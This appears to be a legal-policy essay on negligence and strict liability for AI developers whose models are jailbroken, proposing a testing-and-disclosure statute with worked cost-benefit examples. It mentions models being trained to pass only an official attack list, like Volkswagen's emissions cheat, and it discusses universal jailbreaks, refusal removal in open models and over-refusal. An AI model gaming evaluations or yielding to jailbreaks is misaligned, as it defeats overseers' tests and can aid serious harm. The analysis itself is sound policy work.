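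Courts should be careful with the first kind of evidence too. OpenAI's report was useful to researchers and the public because it was frank about the model's faults. If courts treated every admitted weakness as proof of carelessness, developers would publish less about their models' weaknesses. It is fairer to look at what a company did after it learned of a danger, as the FTC did with Drizly, which had suffered a similar incident two years before its breach. Florida's best allegation on that point is the week of testing for GPT-4o, and California's is the weeks of missed signs before the attack on Hugging Face.

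## Writing a sufficiency test from the record

None of the state laws behind the suits against OpenAI specifies how good a model's safeguards must be. A judge who reaches that question will probably look to the data-breach cases, which resemble jailbreaks in some ways but not others.

### What carries over from data breaches

Data thieves and jailbreakers both try something else when a company's defence holds, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that a jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised even the insurers who covered such losses. Nobody can promise a perfect defence. The CJEU accepted this for data security in the Bulgarian tax agency's case, and Davies reported that his team eventually got past every system it tested.

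Many successful attacks are also old and have known remedies, as was true of the 2002 attack on Guess. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The FTC's usual argument about foreseeability and cost therefore applies to the most basic jailbreaks with little change.

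### Where the comparison breaks down

The hackers who robbed Wyndham's guests weren't authorized to use its network, but someone who jailbreaks a model usually has an account and may be paying for it. The developer can't simply lock such people out, because they use the same interface as everyone else. But it holds their conversations, so it knows far more about them than Wyndham knew about its hackers. An essay on the legal site Lawfare compares this with *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. The essay suggests that such a duty could extend to AI companies, within limits set by the relationship and by how reliable the information is. However, a therapist sees one patient at a time, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, many of them writing crime fiction that could be mistaken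 for threats. A duty to act on serious alerts would therefore be fairer than a duty to notice every threat.

Attempts on a model also take little effort, and a person whom one model refuses can try another. A thief who wants Capita's records has to break into Capita, but somebody who wants help with a weapon can use any model that provides it. A developer could therefore argue that better safeguards would only have sent that person to a competitor. If judges accepted that argument, every developer with weak safeguards could defend itself by pointing to another. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), a proposal by a working group of lawyers and judges, keeps causation out of its test for this kind of duty. A judge who did the same could find a developer's safeguards inadequate and then consider separately whether the inadequacy made a difference.

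Unlike stolen medical records, which do harm because they were private, a model's answer does harm only to the extent that it adds to what the attacker could already find or work out. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay simply because its model was a good teacher. Any calculation of expected harm should therefore count only the added harm, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

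A company that has lost data can still repair its network, but a developer cannot repair the copies of a model that it has published for download. Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks a developer has a stronger claim that harm was unforeseeable when outsiders have retrained its model and it now behaves very differently. That is fair if the change is surprising, but it is a weak excuse for the loss of refusals, which people in the field expect. A judge would therefore have to examine the decision to publish.

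Finally, a handful of companies set the custom. The Sedona Conference defines a custom as a practice that an industry generally follows and that the company should have known about. If two of four leading developers use a defence, it is hard to say whether the industry generally uses it. Choi thinks the small number helps, because developers who use similar methods may agree on standards more easily than software engineers, who never settled what reasonable practice was. Early standards do not yet support this view. He notes that NIST's risk framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment".

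### Who should pay, and who should decide

Choi wants the law to examine the conduct of the people who build and maintain models. Under his version of negligence, a developer must know the techniques common in the field but need not adopt research not yet established in practice. He also considers a softer standard, customary care, which courts apply to doctors. A doctor who follows one accepted school of medicine is not liable merely because another school disagrees. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI better while methods are changing quickly.

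A school-of-thought defense would most help the weakest developers. Because there are so few companies, one of them could describe its own habits as a school of thought, which would ignore the lesson of *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole trade can be careless. The list of worst practices that Choi suggests is more useful. The FTC's complaints served as such a list for data security, and judges can apply one even when experts disagree about the best practice.

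Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would hold companies liable for harm from the most capable models even if they had been careful. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), he compares these models to dynamite. Blasting can throw debris onto a neighbour's roof however careful the crew is, so the law holds the blaster strictly liable. Porcaro argues that the same rule would spare juries from deciphering cutting-edge research and stop companies from passing their costs to the public. He concedes that courts have mostly limited strict liability to physical injury and damage, while the harm from AI hacking so far has mostly been to data.

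Ramakrishnan objects that a developer under strict liability would pay for all the harm its model helps to cause but receive only part of the value the model creates. His example is a question about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse such questions far more often than is good for patients. Courts have also generally declined to apply the dynamite rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them.

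His objection is persuasive for misuse by customers, but less so for a developer that tests a model without safeguards on its own computers, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. In that case the developer itself carries out the dangerous activity, as a blasting company does, and no patient loses an answer if the developer becomes more cautious.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence with an easier route for some victims. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A judge could go further and make the developer prove that it had been careful. This would help a family whose child asked plain questions much more than someone harmed after a difficult jailbreak, since a model that an expert needed weeks to jailbreak has not obviously malfunctioned.

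*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes adding strict-liability criminal offences for developers over public harm and systemic risk, and a separate offence for people who knowingly bypass a model's guardrails. The bypass offence would need an exception for honest testers, who already break developers' terms of use when they look for jailbreaks.

Other proposals concern who should set the standard, and when. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI systems, points out how hard it is for a juror to decide whether an AI company acted reasonably ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. It wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date and companies to have a clear way to meet it in advance. A safe harbour like Ohio's, tied to an outside audit, would provide that. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge legislatures to be careful about letting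 compliance defeat a victim's claim, because rules fall behind the technology and companies can influence the officials who write them.

In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. A spokesperson for Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and OpenAI later withdrew its support, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

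Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have the same trouble with AI that they had with data security. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would raise the standard of data security by charging careful companies less. Insurers sent out long questionnaires, but a company that truthfully reports using encryption may still have set it up badly. Most insurers ended up setting prices by revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower a company's premium. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require audits, tests and reports of harm in advance. A safe harbour that depended on paperwork would have the same weakness as the questionnaires, because a developer could truthfully report a safeguard that worked badly.

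FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids that mistake because applying it requires attacking the model. FAR.AI suggests that governments use the standard when they buy AI services and when they decide which models to examine more closely. It could also serve as evidence in court, as published standards already do in data-breach cases. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit rejected a negligence claim over a breach at the company Silverpop because the claimant had offered no evidence of what care the industry normally took. A published minimum standard would give the victim of a jailbreak that evidence.

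### The Sedona Conference's formula

A floor settles only the easy cases. For the rest, the Sedona Conference offers a version of Judge Hand's formula that compares a company's security with and without one more control, meaning one more protective measure. Leaving the control out is unreasonable if

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden of the security measures, P the probability of harm, and H the size of the harm. The number 1 marks the security the company had, and 2 marks the same security with the control added. The left side is the added burden, and the right side is the expected harm the control would remove.

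In this invented example, a developer has no screening on its model, and the chance that somebody uses the model to cause a $1 billion harm is 2 per cent a year. A basic filter would cost $5 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. Adding a second, stricter filter would cost another $6 million and cut the chance to 0.2 per cent.

| Control left out | Size of harm | Added burden per year | Expected harm removed per year | Leaving it out is |
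|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | $1 billion | $5 million | $15 million | unreasonable |
| Stricter filter | $1 billion | $6 million | $3 million | reasonable |
| Stricter filter | $10 billion | $6 million | $30 million | unreasonable |

The stricter filter becomes worth buying when the harm reaches $2 billion. At $1 billion, even a flawless filter would not be worth buying, because only $5 million of expected harm remains to remove. Two experts could therefore agree about how well the filter works and still disagree about whether the developer needed it, because one imagines a worse crime.

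The burden includes the developer's costs and, according to the Sedona Conference, any loss of usefulness to other people, so false refusals count toward it. If the basic filter's $5 million covers only computing and staff, the burden could rise by $10 million before the result changed. If each false refusal costs a user $1 in lost time, the developer could turn away about 27,000 harmless requests a day before it became reasonable to leave the filter out.

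The working group also settled several points that would come up with models. A judge has to use what the company knew or could have known at the time, so a jailbreak that nobody had thought of does not count against it. A good design is no defence if the company carried it out badly, so Ocean Bank could not have defended itself by pointing to risk scores that went unread. If a company is shown to have departed from industry custom, the burden shifts to the company, which can answer that the custom is foolish, its own risks are different, it used something equally good, or the control was not worth its cost.

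The test's weak point is its reliance on probability estimates. The Sedona Conference anticipated the cynical objection that a judge will pick whatever probability gives the desired result, and answered that security specialists have several established methods for estimating likelihood. Those methods work best when there are many past incidents, and there have been hardly any biological attacks carried out with a model's help. The Conference's working group took no position on how, or whether, to apply its test without figures.

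Companies also face a smaller loss than the formula assumes. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $1 billion and has no insurance. A $10 billion harm would bankrupt it, but its owners would lose only the $1 billion, so the stricter filter saves them about $3 million a year in expected losses and costs $6 million. They would be better off financially without the filter, even though a court would later call leaving it out unreasonable. Both van der Merwe and colleagues and Ramakrishnan conclude that lawsuits alone cannot produce enough care against the largest harms. Some duties therefore have to apply before anyone is hurt.

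### A draft test

A statute could combine these proposals in four clauses. The numbers are only placeholders.

1. Before releasing a model, and after any major change to its safeguards, a developer must run the current official list of known attacks on the system as users will have it. No attack may obtain real help with more than a quarter of the harmful requests in any listed subject. Real help means help that adds materially to what the person could get from public sources. The system may refuse no more than 1 per cent of a matching list of harmless requests.

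2. A developer must have outside experts attack the system for at least 500 hours before release. It must accept reports of jailbreaks from anyone and answer them within three working days. Within 14 days it must block a universal jailbreak in every product that uses the model, or switch off the affected ability until it can. Its staff must review the most serious alerts within 24 hours.

3. When a claimant seeks damages for harm done with a model's help, the claimant must name a precaution that the developer left out. If the developer complied with clauses 1 and 2 and kept records to show it, the claimant must prove that leaving out the precaution was unreasonable under the Sedona formula. If not, the developer must prove that leaving it out was reasonable.

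4. A court or agency that finds a violation must order particular acts by particular dates. A developer may substitute another measure if it first shows the agency that the substitute works at least as well.

Clause 1 sets a success rate because the M.D. Anderson ruling exposed a gap in rules that require only "a mechanism". A regulator could enforce the clause without waiting for someone to be harmed. Passing the test improves the developer's position under clause 3 but does not give it immunity.

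Clause 2 addresses a problem that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe from experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about weapons only from people who sign strict confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, tell every affected developer and publish how long each repair took. The CERT Coordination Center has done this kind of work for ordinary software since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more testing, but his proposal would also expose his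 own clients to scrutiny.

A developer may also ignore a report because an answer would prove that it knew of the danger. Clause 3 reduces that temptation, since a developer without records loses the easier burden of proof. Ramakrishnan would go further and let courts award extra damages against a developer that had failed to look for harm or disclose it. For catastrophes, he suggests that legislatures consider penalties when a developer skipped a concrete precaution that at least one comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. With so few developers, this is a better test than industry custom, because a claimant needs to find only one competitor that took the precaution.

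Clause 4 follows from the LabMD ruling, which struck down an order to maintain a "reasonably designed" programme. American judges would also have to consider free speech. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) reports several legal scholars' view that the First Amendment probably protects much of what models write, partly because users have a right to receive information. An order to run a test or review alerts is easier to defend on First Amendment grounds than an order never to discuss a subject.

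### Three invented developers

Suppose Alder sells access to a powerful model. The company has passed the official list, paid for 600 hours of outside attacks and answered every report on time. A skilled criminal spends six weeks and dozens of accounts finding a new jailbreak, then uses the model in an attack that costs a hospital group $300 million. The group's lawyers point to the stricter filter from the earlier example, which a competitor was using. Because Alder kept its records, the lawyers have to prove that Alder should have used the filter too.

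The judge looks at the harm Alder could have foreseen, not the $300 million in harm that followed. If the foreseeable harm was about $1 billion, the hospitals lose. If Alder's own risk assessment mentioned a $10 billion attack, the hospitals win unless Alder can show that its assessors exaggerated.

Birch has also passed the list when a student reports a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Birch blocks it in its chat service nine days later, but not in its programming assistant, which uses the same model. Two months after the report, a thief uses the student's method in the assistant to break into a payroll company. Birch missed the 14-day deadline for the assistant, so it must prove that copying a block it had already built was not worth the trouble, which it can hardly do. The judge orders Birch to do three things whose violation can be proved without an expert: install the block in the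 assistant within a week, keep a list of the products that use each model, and check all of those products before closing a report.

Cedar is a small company that publishes models for anyone to download. Since users can train the refusals out, Cedar has to run the official list on a copy with the refusals removed. Its first model passes because its answers on weapons add nothing to what a good library offers. Its second is much more capable and fails, so if somebody sues, Cedar must justify having published it.

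Suppose publishing the second model adds 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm, or $30 million a year in expected harm. Keeping the model on Cedar's own servers would remove most of that risk but cost users and researchers $20 million a year in lost benefits. If keeping it there would remove more than $20 million of the $30 million, publishing was unreasonable. Cedar could instead have removed the most dangerous material from the training data for $4 million a year, including the model's lost usefulness. If that cuts the added chance to 1 percentage point, it removes $20 million a year of expected harm, so Cedar had to do it. The remaining $10 million a year is less than the benefit of publishing, so Cedar may then publish.

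| Developer | Official list | Testing and repair | Who has to prove the point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Passed | On time | The claimant | Adequate if the foreseeable harm was $1 billion, inadequate if it was $10 billion |
| Birch | Passed | Missed the deadline in one product | Birch | Inadequate |
| Cedar, second model | Failed | Cannot repair copies after release | Cedar | Adequate only if it cleaned the training data first |

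Cedar's case is the hardest to judge. The copies stay in circulation for years, so the judge has to add up harms and benefits over time, while the model's contribution shrinks as others publish better ones. Some people will also reject any formula that accepts a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster so that researchers can have the model. A legislature that agreed with them could set a ceiling on the risk, whatever the benefit, and accept that some useful models would stay private.

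### Objections

Clause 3 still depends on what was reasonable, so developers will call it vague. Choi himself warns that reasonableness works badly where experts are deeply divided. But clause 3 applies only to past events, for which a judge has evidence, and the claimant must name one precaution instead of criticising a whole programme. A developer's day-to-day duties have numbers and dates. Some close cases would remain, as the Third Circuit told Wyndham they always do.

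A more serious problem is that a developer could train its model to resist the official list and nothing else. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests, and researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. The agency could likewise test the public service without notice, and it could keep part of the list secret and change it often. FAR.AI deliberately held back some of its attacks. The 500 hours of free-form attacks would also catch some models that had only learned the list. But a developer could hire lenient testers, and there are few independent ones. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading companies founded many of the testing groups and may still hold shares in those companies. The agency would have to approve the testers and require them to disclose such holdings.

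The list will also go out of date, as the FTC's advice on changing passwords did. FAR.AI promises to raise its standard as attacks change, but the slow revision of the Safeguards Rule showed that a government agency needs more than a promise. The statute should therefore name the body that keeps the list rather than the attacks themselves. Each item could expire after a year unless the body renews it, and developers could have 60 days to prepare for each new one. An attack that spreads within hours would still be too fast for the list, so only the duty to repair would cover it.

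The last objection is that any such law will make models refuse too much. People rarely sue when a chatbot wrongly refuses them, so judges would hear mostly from people its answers had harmed. The draft counts false refusals twice, as a ceiling in clause 1 and as part of the burden in clause 3. The ceiling will work only if it is measured on harmless requests from the people most likely to run into the filter, such as chemistry students and security engineers. If it is measured on everyday traffic, a filter could refuse most of these people's requests and still seem to refuse almost nothing.
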